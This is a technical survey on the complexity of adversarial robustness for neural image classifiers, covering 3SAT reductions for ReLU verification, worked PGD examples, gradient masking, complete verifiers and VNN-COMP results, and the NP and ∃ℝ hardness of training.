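If one variable of the clause moves a small distance t towards the nearer end of its interval while the others stay fixed, D falls by t, so −D/3 rises by t/3. L rises or falls by t/3, so min(L, ⅓) falls by at most t/3, and the clause's contribution can't fall. (If a variable occurs more than once in a clause, these amounts grow in proportion.) Since this is true of every clause, the output never falls as the variable moves. Moving each variable in turn takes x to its nearest corner without lowering the output, so some corner attains the maximum.

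The final step of the reduction uses a classifier that changes its label when g exceeds m/3 − 1/6. The input under attack is the centre of the box, where every literal is ½, so each clause contributes −1/6 and g is −m/6, below the threshold. The box is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around this input. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches m/3 somewhere in the ball and the label changes. Otherwise, g is at most (m − 1)/3, which is below the threshold, so the label is the same throughout the ball. A fast algorithm for deciding whether adversarial examples exist would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

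The hardness does not depend on the radius of ½, which is very large for an image. Multiplying the first-layer weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting the biases gives a network with the same outputs on a ball of radius ε as the original has on the ball of radius ½. For ε = 8/255, the weights grow by a factor of about 16. The problem also stays hard in finite precision, as long as the computer can represent the corners exactly, because the maximum is at a corner.

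Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. He counted the unsatisfied clauses by trying every assignment and maximized the networks with an independent solver, and the results agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴. Wurm built a different network with two hidden layers for the same purpose. At each corner of the box, it outputs the number of satisfied clauses, and no real input, inside or outside it, gives a higher output than the corner it rounds to.

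Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, if that layer can be wide. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification over a box remains NP-complete for ReLU networks at most four units wide, if the networks can be deep.

### A worked instance with three variables

Three variables allow eight patterns of negation in a clause, and each resulting clause is false at exactly one corner of the cube. For example, "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" is false only at (0, 0, 0). The instance consists of the other seven clauses, which gives a network of 28 ReLUs. The corner (0, 0, 0) satisfies all seven clauses, and every other corner satisfies six, so g is 7/3 at (0, 0, 0) and 2 at the other corners. The label changes when g exceeds 7/3 − 1/6 = 13/6, so (0, 0, 0) is the only adversarial corner.

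All eight corners are strict local maxima. To see this, split the cube into eight smaller cubes with sides of ½, one around each corner. For a point x, let s be the sum of the distances from its three coordinates to those of its nearest corner. Every clause contains all three variables, so D = s in each of them. A clause that the nearest corner satisfies contributes at most (1 − s)/3. If the nearest corner violates the clause, all three literals are near 0, L equals s/3, and the contribution is zero or negative. Hence

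$$g(x)\le \tfrac73-\tfrac73 s \ \text{ near } (0,0,0), \qquad g(x)\le 2-2s \ \text{ near any other corner.}$$

Within its own small cube, each corner is therefore strictly higher than every other point.

Gradient ascent ends at the corner nearest its start. The proof of the identity showed that no clause pushes a coordinate away from its nearer end. In this instance, at least five of the seven clauses push each coordinate towards that end with a slope of ⅓ or more each, so the total slope is at least 5/3 in every coordinate. At most two clauses fail to push a given coordinate. One is the clause that the nearest corner violates. The other is a clause with a single true literal, and it fails to push only if the variable in that literal is farther from its nearer end than the other two variables combined are from theirs, which can be the case for only one clause at a time. Each step moves the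 coordinates farther from ½ until they reach the boundary of the box, so ascent reaches the nearest corner with plain or signed gradient steps of any size. PGD from a uniformly random start therefore succeeds with probability 1/8, which is the probability that the start lies in the small cube around (0, 0, 0).

The gradient at the starting point does not indicate whether ascent will change the label. The points (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) have the same output, −7/15, and the same slope, 7/3, towards the nearer end in every coordinate. Ascent from the first point reaches an output of 7/3 and changes the label, while ascent from the second stops at 2.

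The unaltered input is a poor starting point for the ascent here, although it was the best one for linear networks with squared loss. At the centre, all the literal units are exactly at their kinks, where software usually takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0. Only the overflow units then contribute to the gradient, giving a slope of +⅓ in each coordinate, so the ascent goes to (1, 1, 1), the corner farthest from the adversarial one.

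Random restarts are enough for an instance this small, since the chance that 35 starts all fail is below 1%. Now suppose we place 20 copies side by side, each with its own three variables, and add up their outputs. The new network has 60 inputs and 560 ReLUs, and only one corner satisfies all 140 clauses. PGD finds that corner from one random start with probability 1/8²⁰, about one in 10¹⁸. Yet we can solve the copies separately by evaluating only 160 corners in total. An instance on which PGD almost always fails may therefore still be easy for another method. The case for hardness rests on formulas that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

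Adding the missing clause back gives a network that is robust at the centre. With eight clauses, every corner violates exactly one, so every corner has the value 7/3 and the threshold rises to 5/2. PGD now always stops 1/6 below the threshold. An unlucky run on the seven-clause network also stops 1/6 below its threshold, reaching 2 when the threshold is 13/6, so we cannot tell from the shortfall of a failed attack which of the two networks is robust. We can tell by checking all eight corners when there are three variables, but n variables give 2ⁿ corners.

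### Approximate answers are hard too

Adversarial training might need only an attack that is guaranteed to come close to the maximum, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee more than 90% of the maximum for all networks. This follows from a theorem that Håstad published in 2001. For any fixed fraction above 7/8, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than that fraction of the clauses. Soltanalian uses the fraction 9/10. The maximum of the clause network is then m/3 for formulas of the first kind and at most 3m/10 for formulas of the second. An attack that always reached more than 90% of the maximum would distinguish the two, because it would find an output above 3m/10 only when the formula is satisfiable.

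Choosing a corner at random still gives a weak guarantee. A random assignment violates a clause on three different variables with probability 1/8, so a random corner reaches 7/8 of m/3 on average. In the seven-clause instance, the eight corners average 49/24, which is 7/8 of 7/3. Guaranteeing more than 7/8 on these networks is NP-hard.

The worst-case loss is harder to approximate than the worst-case output. If we set the threshold halfway between the two cases, at 19m/60, and apply the logistic loss to the distance from it, the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^{m/60}) when the formula is satisfiable and at most log(1 + e^{−m/60}) otherwise. With 600 clauses these values are about 10 and less than 0.00005, and their ratio grows exponentially with m. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the worst-case loss of every ReLU network to within any constant factor. Multiplying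 the output weights by a large number would give the same effect with ordinary 3SAT, but here no weight exceeds 1. The wide margin is also why the hardness survives small random noise in all the weights, as Soltanalian shows.

The problem remains hard for networks with smooth units such as tanh or the sigmoid, even without requiring an exact answer. Bournez and colleagues show that, for such networks six units wide, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in the box has an output within δ of a target region or all outputs stay more than 2δ away. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units because such units make a related problem tractable, but that problem replaces the fixed limit on the size of the perturbation with a penalty, and their guarantee requires the penalty to be large.

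Instead of fixing ε, an algorithm can try to approximate the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this size in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The result applies equally to attacks and certificates, because if an algorithm certifies a radius r and guarantees that the true size is at most αr, then αr overestimates the true size by at most a factor of α.

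Their proof starts from the set cover problem: given d sets that together contain n elements, find the fewest that still contain them all. Approximating set cover within the same logarithmic factor is known to be NP-hard. In a simplified version with inputs of 0 or 1, the network has one input per set, and an input of 1 means the set is chosen. Each element has a hidden unit that outputs 1 if some chosen set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The network's output is positive only when all n hidden units output 1. Starting from the all-zero input, the smallest number of inputs that must change to make the output positive is therefore the number of sets in the smallest cover.

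With real-valued inputs, this network would accept fractional covers, which can be smaller than any true cover and which linear programming finds quickly. For example, given three elements and the three sets that each contain two of them, any true cover needs two sets, but setting all three inputs to ½ covers every element for a total change of 1.5. Weng and colleagues therefore add units that count a set as chosen only if its input is above 1 − 1/d. If the smallest cover has k sets, a perturbation must then exceed k(1 − 1/d) to change the label, and one only slightly larger can do so, so the distance again determines k. In this proof n is the number of elements, which is smaller than the number of neurons, so the constant in front of the logarithm depends on which of the two is counted.

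They also prove a lower bound on the running time under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which is that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^{δn} steps in the worst case for some δ > 0. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm achieves the logarithmic factor in time 2^{o(n^c)}, where c is a fixed constant between 0 and 1.

Approximation is hard for every finite factor, not only logarithmic ones. Let a classifier change its label when the output of Wurm's network exceeds m − ½, and start from the centre of the cube, where the output is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, a change of ½ in each coordinate is enough to change the label. If it is not, the output is at most m − 1 for every real input, so no perturbation of any size changes the label. An algorithm that guaranteed any finite factor would have to separate these two cases, and so would solve 3SAT.

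### What the theorems leave open about a trained network

Even if P ≠ NP, these theorems do not rule out a fast method that fails only on rare networks, and their relevance to practice is open to dispute. Marro and Lombardi argue that the worst case is informative because trained networks can learn functions as complicated as logic formulas. But 3SAT is also NP-hard, and programs that solve logic formulas often do well on the instances people give them. Katz and colleagues compare their own verifier to these programs. In their experiments, it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

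The problem is provably easy for some restricted classes of classifiers. Marro and Lombardi mention classifiers that threshold a degree-two polynomial, for which a polynomial-time algorithm either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. Soltanalian lists cases his theorem does not cover, including monotone networks, networks with a fixed number of inputs, and networks with large margins produced by training.

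The number of unstable ReLUs is the property on his list that is easiest to relate to a particular network. A ReLU is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. All other ReLUs act as fixed affine maps on that set. If k ReLUs are unstable, trying every on-off combination takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs for each wrong label, regardless of the network's size. In the seven-clause instance, all 28 ReLUs are unstable, so the limit is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. A network with a million ReLUs, of which only ten are unstable around a given image, would need at most 1,024 linear programs per wrong label.

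## How close attacks and exact solvers come to the worst case in trained networks

On small trained networks, gradient attacks usually come within a few percent of the exact worst case. Nobody can compute the worst case for every image on large networks, so most published robustness figures count an image as robust if the attacks tried on it failed. Some networks have gradients that lead attacks away from the worst perturbation, and training alone can produce such networks.

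### Similar local maxima

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, with and without adversarial training, they ran PGD 20 times around the same image, each time from a uniformly random point of the perturbation set. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. They then picked five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For a given image and network, the final losses lay close together, with no outliers.

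The runs found more than one maximum. The distances between their end points were close to those expected for random points of the cube, and the angles were close to 90°. PGD therefore finds many different perturbations that are about equally harmful. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

They also conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. If PGD reached such a maximum from one starting point in 10,000, the chance of all 100,000 runs missing it would be about 0.005%. If PGD reached it from one in a million, that chance would be about 90%.

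PGD runs can end at similar losses without any of them finding the global maximum. In a network made of 20 copies of the seven-clause instance, PGD reaches the maximum of 7/3 in each copy with probability 1/8 and otherwise stops at 2. Differences between copies mostly average out, so the final outputs have a mean of 40.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 100,000 runs would most likely reach 43.3 or 43.7. The global maximum is 46.7, and the chance that any of the runs finds it is about one in 10 trillion. Nobody knows how closely trained networks resemble this one, and the restart experiment could not have distinguished them from it.

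*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in networks with random weights, as at the start of training, and one hidden layer of softplus units. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU. The loss is the squared error, and the perturbation set is a small ℓ₂ ball. With high probability, ascent with a small enough step size η takes at most O(1/η²) steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball that is within O(√η) of a local maximum.

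In the proof, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so each step that stays inside raises the loss by at least a fixed multiple of η, and the ascent must eventually reach the surface. The surface has no saddle points where the ascent could stall, so it moves towards a local maximum.

The assumptions are far from practice. The number of hidden units must be at least of order d^{5/2} for d inputs, which is about 17 million for MNIST and 520 million for CIFAR10, up to a constant factor. Deng and colleagues also assume that the network's output differs from the label by at least a fixed amount everywhere in the ball. This rules out points where the output equals the label, which formed the valley between the two maxima in the V-shaped loss and in linear networks. The theorem covers the inner problem before training changes any weights, and it does not compare the local maximum with the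 global one.

### How an exact solver works

To learn how much an attack misses, one needs the true optimum. A complete verifier can find it, given enough time. The classical way is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU computes y = max(0, z), and z can range from l to u over the perturbation set, with l < 0 < u. The program gives it a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

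$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. Only unstable ReLUs need a variable like a.

The solver starts by letting a be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The limit u·a rises with a and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls, so y can be largest where the two are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

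$$y \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The relaxed program allows some outputs that the network cannot produce, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is already below the threshold at which the label changes, the network is robust at that input. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two, one with the unit on and one with it off. It bounds each part again, discards the parts that cannot cross the threshold, and splits the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case it has to try exponentially many combinations.

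Current verifiers mostly avoid the linear programs, because graphics processors can compute slightly looser bounds for thousands of subproblems at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main methods. The crudest, interval bound propagation, passes a lowest and a highest value for each unit from layer to layer but does not track how the units depend on each other. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the interval method gives bounds of −4 and 4.

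CROWN avoids this by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines and substituting these lines back to the input, where x₂ cancels. The upper line is the one given earlier. The lower line is λz, where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. The variant α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to make the bound as tight as it can.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the whole procedure:

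$$f(\delta) = \max(0,\,\delta) - 2\max(0,\,\delta - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1.$$

Its graph is flat at 0 up to δ = 0, rises to 0.5 at δ = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at δ = 1. Suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 0.6. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. With straight lines, the first ReLU is at most (1 + δ)/2 and the second is at least λ(δ − 0.5), so

$$f(\delta) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \lambda + \left(\tfrac12 - 2\lambda\right)\delta.$$

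The best slope is λ = 1/4, which gives a bound of 0.75, better than 1 but still above 0.6. The verifier then splits on the first ReLU. If δ ≤ 0, both units are off and f is 0. If δ ≥ 0, the first unit equals δ, and choosing λ = 1/2 for the second gives f ≤ 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the proof is complete. An attack that starts from a small positive δ reaches 0.5, which matches the upper bound, so 0.5 is the exact maximum in this case.

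### Attack distances against exact optima

Marro and Lombardi used such a solver, MIPVerify, to measure how close attacks come to the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the label. They tested 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR10 images. For each dataset, they used three architectures and trained each in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an extra term that makes more ReLUs stable. On every image, they ran six attacks, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method, along with random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example. They then ran MIPVerify on the same image.

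On average, the attacks overestimated the true distance by 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR10. The error was smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR10 images. A straight line predicted the true distance from the attacks' distance almost perfectly (R² of 0.992 and 0.997). A faster setting of the attacks, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, was about as accurate, with average errors of 4.65% and 2.04%.

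An error of this size has a limited effect on a robustness score at a fixed ε. If the attack overestimates an image's distance by 4%, the score wrongly counts that image as robust only when the true distance is between ε/1.04 and ε.

This is the best available evidence that attacks come close to the worst case, but it covers only networks that MIPVerify could handle. These networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones classified at most 56% of the CIFAR10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and settings that gave enough accuracy and still allowed the solver to finish. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per image-network pair.

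Even so, the averages exclude the 11.95% of MNIST examples and 16.30% of CIFAR10 examples for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum. The attacks may have done worse on these examples, which were harder to solve. If the attacks were 20% off on them, the overall averages would be about 6.0% for MNIST and 5.1% for CIFAR10.

### How far complete verifiers scale

The yearly competition VNN-COMP measures how much verifiers have improved since then. Its organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP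 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven in its final ranking. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, has won every year since 2021.

In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (94%), finding counterexamples for 1,182 and proving the property for the other 1,982. This rate is weak evidence of how it would perform on typical image classifiers, because almost a third of the instances come from one text benchmark whose networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. Other benchmarks leave out easy cases on purpose. For two small vision transformers, for example, the proposers dropped every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example or a simple bound proved robustness.

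One entry, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. So on these benchmarks PGD alone found most of the known counterexamples, and branching mattered mainly for proving that no counterexample exists.

Six networks contributed by Konstantin Kaulen give the clearest evidence of verifiers' current limits. They were trained using certified bounds, which usually makes verification easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. An undecided image may or may not be robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

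| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

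At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, the best available verifier cannot determine which network is more robust.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its instances the adversary can change only a single pixel. The number of unstable ReLUs matters more. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. One way to do this is to use the identity z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z). If a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is always on and passes z through unchanged. The right-hand side gives the same value with two unstable ReLUs, so the verifier has more cases to consider even though the network's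 robustness is unchanged.

Memory is another limit, because the weights and the coefficients of the bounds normally have to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units for a batch of 2,048 inputs. Splitting both weights and coefficients between two processors halved this, but made the bounds much looser on networks with several layers. Splitting only the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. Once branching starts, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights helps less.

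Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but the network runs in floating point, so a result close to the threshold may not hold when the network runs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or that lacked a counterexample, although α,β-CROWN gave only one.

### When gradients mislead an attack

PGD can fail on a network that isn't robust. In the two-ReLU example, f is flat for negative δ, so an attack that starts there has zero gradient and never moves. A uniformly random start lands there half the time. Researchers call it gradient masking when harmful perturbations exist but the network's gradients don't help an attack find them.

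Rounding the input is a simple way to cause it. For example, the linear classifier with w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) has a margin of 0.4 at x = (1, 1, 1), and the worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 lowers it to 0.3. Suppose we round each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying.

1. The rounding function is a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero as well.
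3. PGD started at x therefore stays at x, where the margin is still 0.4.
4. The adversary may still choose the input (0.9, 1.1, 0.9), which rounding leaves unchanged, and there the margin is 0.3.

The rounded classifier is as vulnerable as before, but PGD no longer finds the weakness. Random restarts would find it, because a random point rounds to the worst corner with probability 1/64, but with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit that probability would be 1/4⁷⁸⁴. A better attack ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient and reaches the worst corner in one step.

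Large scores have a similar effect. If we multiply the classifier's score by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the slope of the logistic loss at a margin of 0.4 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁷¹. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD stops again. Attacking the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem. Defensive distillation, an early defence, enlarged the scores in a similar way, and Marro and Lombardi list it among the many defences that later attacks broke.

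Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They adapted attacks to each of the seven, and broke six completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD held up better, and Deng and colleagues name it as the exception to a pattern of new attacks defeating defences. But no fixed attack can rule out masking. The competition's SoundnessBench networks contain counterexamples planted to be hard for PGD to find, so it is at least possible to build networks with the isolated maxima that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out.

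### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also arise unintentionally when training uses a one-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, to save computation. Suppose the loss in one direction has the shape of f, with a hump of height 0.5 in the middle and a value of 0 at δ = 1. The slope at δ = 0.05 is +1, so a single full-size step from there takes the attack past the hump to δ = 1, where the loss is 0. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs the hump and finds a loss of about 0.5.

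Early in training, the loss is often close to linear across the perturbation set, so the end point of a one-step attack is nearly the worst input. Lowering the loss there makes the network more robust. But the weight update uses only the loss at that end point. It can lower this loss by flattening the whole slope, or by bending the loss so that it rises and then falls again before the end of the step. Once the loss has bent, the one-step attack produces harmless inputs, so training no longer lowers the higher loss partway along the step.

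When a network is trained against a one-step attack, its accuracy against that attack can stay high while its accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to almost nothing. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They detected it by checking a few training examples with PGD, and stopped training when accuracy against PGD fell. Mądry and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that slightly stronger attacks could still find high losses on networks trained against one-step attacks.

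The result limits what we can conclude from the comparison with MIPVerify. An attack may be within a few percent of the optimum on one network and fail completely on another trained against it, because any change that makes the attack fail lowers the training loss. Marro and Lombardi say that their figures may not hold for other defended models.

For this reason, researchers usually test a defence with attacks it was not trained against. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD in 2017. The highest certified accuracy in the table above, for the same dataset and ε, is 35.49%. The 74% and 35.49% come from different networks,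 so the gap of almost 40 points does not measure how often AutoAttack misses an adversarial example.

### Adding random noise to the weights

The networks that defeat exact solvers may be rare cases that depend on finely tuned weights. The simplex method for linear programming has rare hard cases of this kind. It takes exponentially long on specially built problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast on average. If verification behaved the same way, the hardness theorems would matter little for networks whose weights contain some randomness.

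Soltanalian proves that very small random noise in a network's parameters does not make complete verification tractable, under a standard complexity assumption. An adversary first picks a network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. If some complete verifier ran in expected time polynomial in the network's size for every network the adversary could pick, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most theorists think NP is not contained in BPP.

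The proof uses the clause network with the wide gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. For m clauses, the maximum output is at least m/60 above the threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. Soltanalian adds up how far each weight's noise can move the output anywhere in the box. The total is at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half the gap of 0.0167m. Since the total is a sum of many independent amounts, it is rarely far from its average, and the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^{−m/8}. A fixed gap, such as the 1/6 in ordinary 3SAT, would not be enough, because the bound on the noise already exceeds 1/6 at 19 clauses.

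The supposed verifier would then give a randomized algorithm for 3SAT:

1. Turn the formula into a clause network with at least 64 clauses, repeating the formula if necessary.
2. Add the noise to the weights.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if it reports that the label can change.

The noise changes the answer with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and approximating Gaussian noise on a computer adds at most another 1%. The total is far below 1/3.

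This proof would fail if the noise were twice as large, because the average bound would exceed the gap, so stronger noise might still make verification easy. The theorem also lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added. Gradient descent does not choose weights to encode a 3SAT formula, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem shows only that random noise of this size cannot by itself explain why they are tractable, so any explanation has to use something else about how training chooses weights.

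## Complexity of choosing robust weights

If the adversary may not change the input (ε = 0), the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss and the outer problem is ordinary training. An algorithm that found the best robust weights for every ε would therefore also solve ordinary training exactly, which is hard even for very small networks. An adversary with ε > 0 can make the problem harder, to a degree that depends on which weights the defender may use.

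### Three units are enough

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1992) studied networks with two hidden units and one output unit. Each is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds classifies every example in a given list correctly. The network always has three units, but the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem.

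Their proof starts from set splitting, the problem of dividing n elements into two teams so that no group on a given list lies entirely in one team. This is NP-complete even if every group has at most three elements. Suppose that the output unit is on exactly when both hidden units are on. Each element gets one input, and there are three kinds of training example:

- the all-zero input, labelled positive
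- for each element, the input with a single 1 in that element's place, labelled negative
- for each group, the input with a 1 for each of its members, labelled positive

If a valid split exists, the first hidden unit can use weight −1 for team one and 2 for team two, with a threshold of −½. The second unit can do the same with the teams exchanged. Every single-element input then switches off its own team's unit. Every group has at least one member outside team one and at most two inside it, so its weighted sum at the first unit is at least 2 − 2 = 0, and the unit stays on. By symmetry, the second unit also stays on for every group.

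Conversely, suppose some weights fit all the examples. Let team one contain the elements whose inputs switch off the first unit, and let team two contain the rest. The first unit is on when a·x + b > 0. It is on for the all-zero input, so b > 0. If a group of k elements lay entirely in team one, each element's weight would be at most −b, so a·x + b on the group's input would be at most −kb + b, which is zero or less. The unit would then be off, although the group's label is positive. By the same argument, no group lies entirely in team two, so the split is valid.

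When there are three elements and the groups are the three possible pairs, two elements are always on the same team, so no weights fit the seven examples. Blum and Rivest added more examples to remove the assumption about the output unit.

Choosing robust weights is NP-hard for small positive ε as well as for ε = 0. In the construction above, every weighted sum that matters is at least ½ away from its threshold, and the absolute weights of a unit add up to at most 2n, so changing each input by less than 1/(4n) changes no label. For any ε below 1/(4n), weights that classify all the examples robustly therefore exist exactly when a valid split exists.

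### Why unknown weights lead to ∃ℝ

Threshold units with inputs of 0 and 1 need weights with at most polynomially many digits, so the weights are a short proof that a fit exists, and the training problem is in NP. ReLU networks with real-valued outputs can need irrational weights, whose digits cannot be written out in full. Their training problem belongs to ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals.

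∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. It includes NP because the equation x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, so the system can express any logic formula. It is part of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe ∃ℝ is larger than NP and smaller than PSPACE, but have proved neither.

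Even short systems can be very difficult to solve. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) gives the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A short system can express whether a given square is big enough, but mathematicians only know that the smallest side length is between 3.788 and 3.878.

Training leads to polynomials because it multiplies unknown weights together. When we attack a network, the weights are known constants, so every unit computes a linear function of the unknown input as long as no ReLU switches. During training, the inputs are known but the weights are not. A signal that passes through one hidden unit is multiplied by two unknown weights, and in a deeper network by one per layer.

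Abrahamsen and colleagues use this to encode arbitrary polynomial systems. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each unit simply passes on its weighted sum. Suppose a path from an input to an output has the weights y and z. A training example that feeds 1 into this path and 0 into all the others, with a target of 1, forces yz = 1. Other examples force two weights to be equal or three weights to add up to zero. Sums and inverses are enough to express any product, because

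$$\frac1x-\frac1{x+1}=\frac{1}{x^2+x}, \qquad xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2}{2}.$$

The left-hand identity gives x² + x as the inverse of a difference of inverses, and subtracting x leaves x². The right-hand identity then gives products from squares.

For example, the constraints xy = 1 and x = y + y require x² = 2, so every perfect fit has an irrational weight even though the training data consist of zeros and ones. Repeated squaring also produces numbers far too long to write out. Starting from 2 and squaring 20 times takes only 20 equations but gives a number with more than a million binary digits. The weights therefore no longer serve as the short proof that NP requires.

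Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can reach a given training error is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the error must be zero and there are only three outputs. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results, credits Zhang with a similar theorem in 1992 for networks in which some weights are given in advance.

### One output is easier than two

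The networks of Abrahamsen and colleagues leave out many connections, and the proof depends on which ones. With all connections present, the same problem would be an easy matrix factorization. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this limitation by proving ∃ℝ-completeness for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. The result holds even if the data contain only 13 different target values and the training error must be zero.

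With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete. The reason is that a ReLU lets us move a positive factor from outside to inside:

$$v\,\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)=\pm\max\big(0,\;|v|\,w\cdot x+|v|\,b\big).$$

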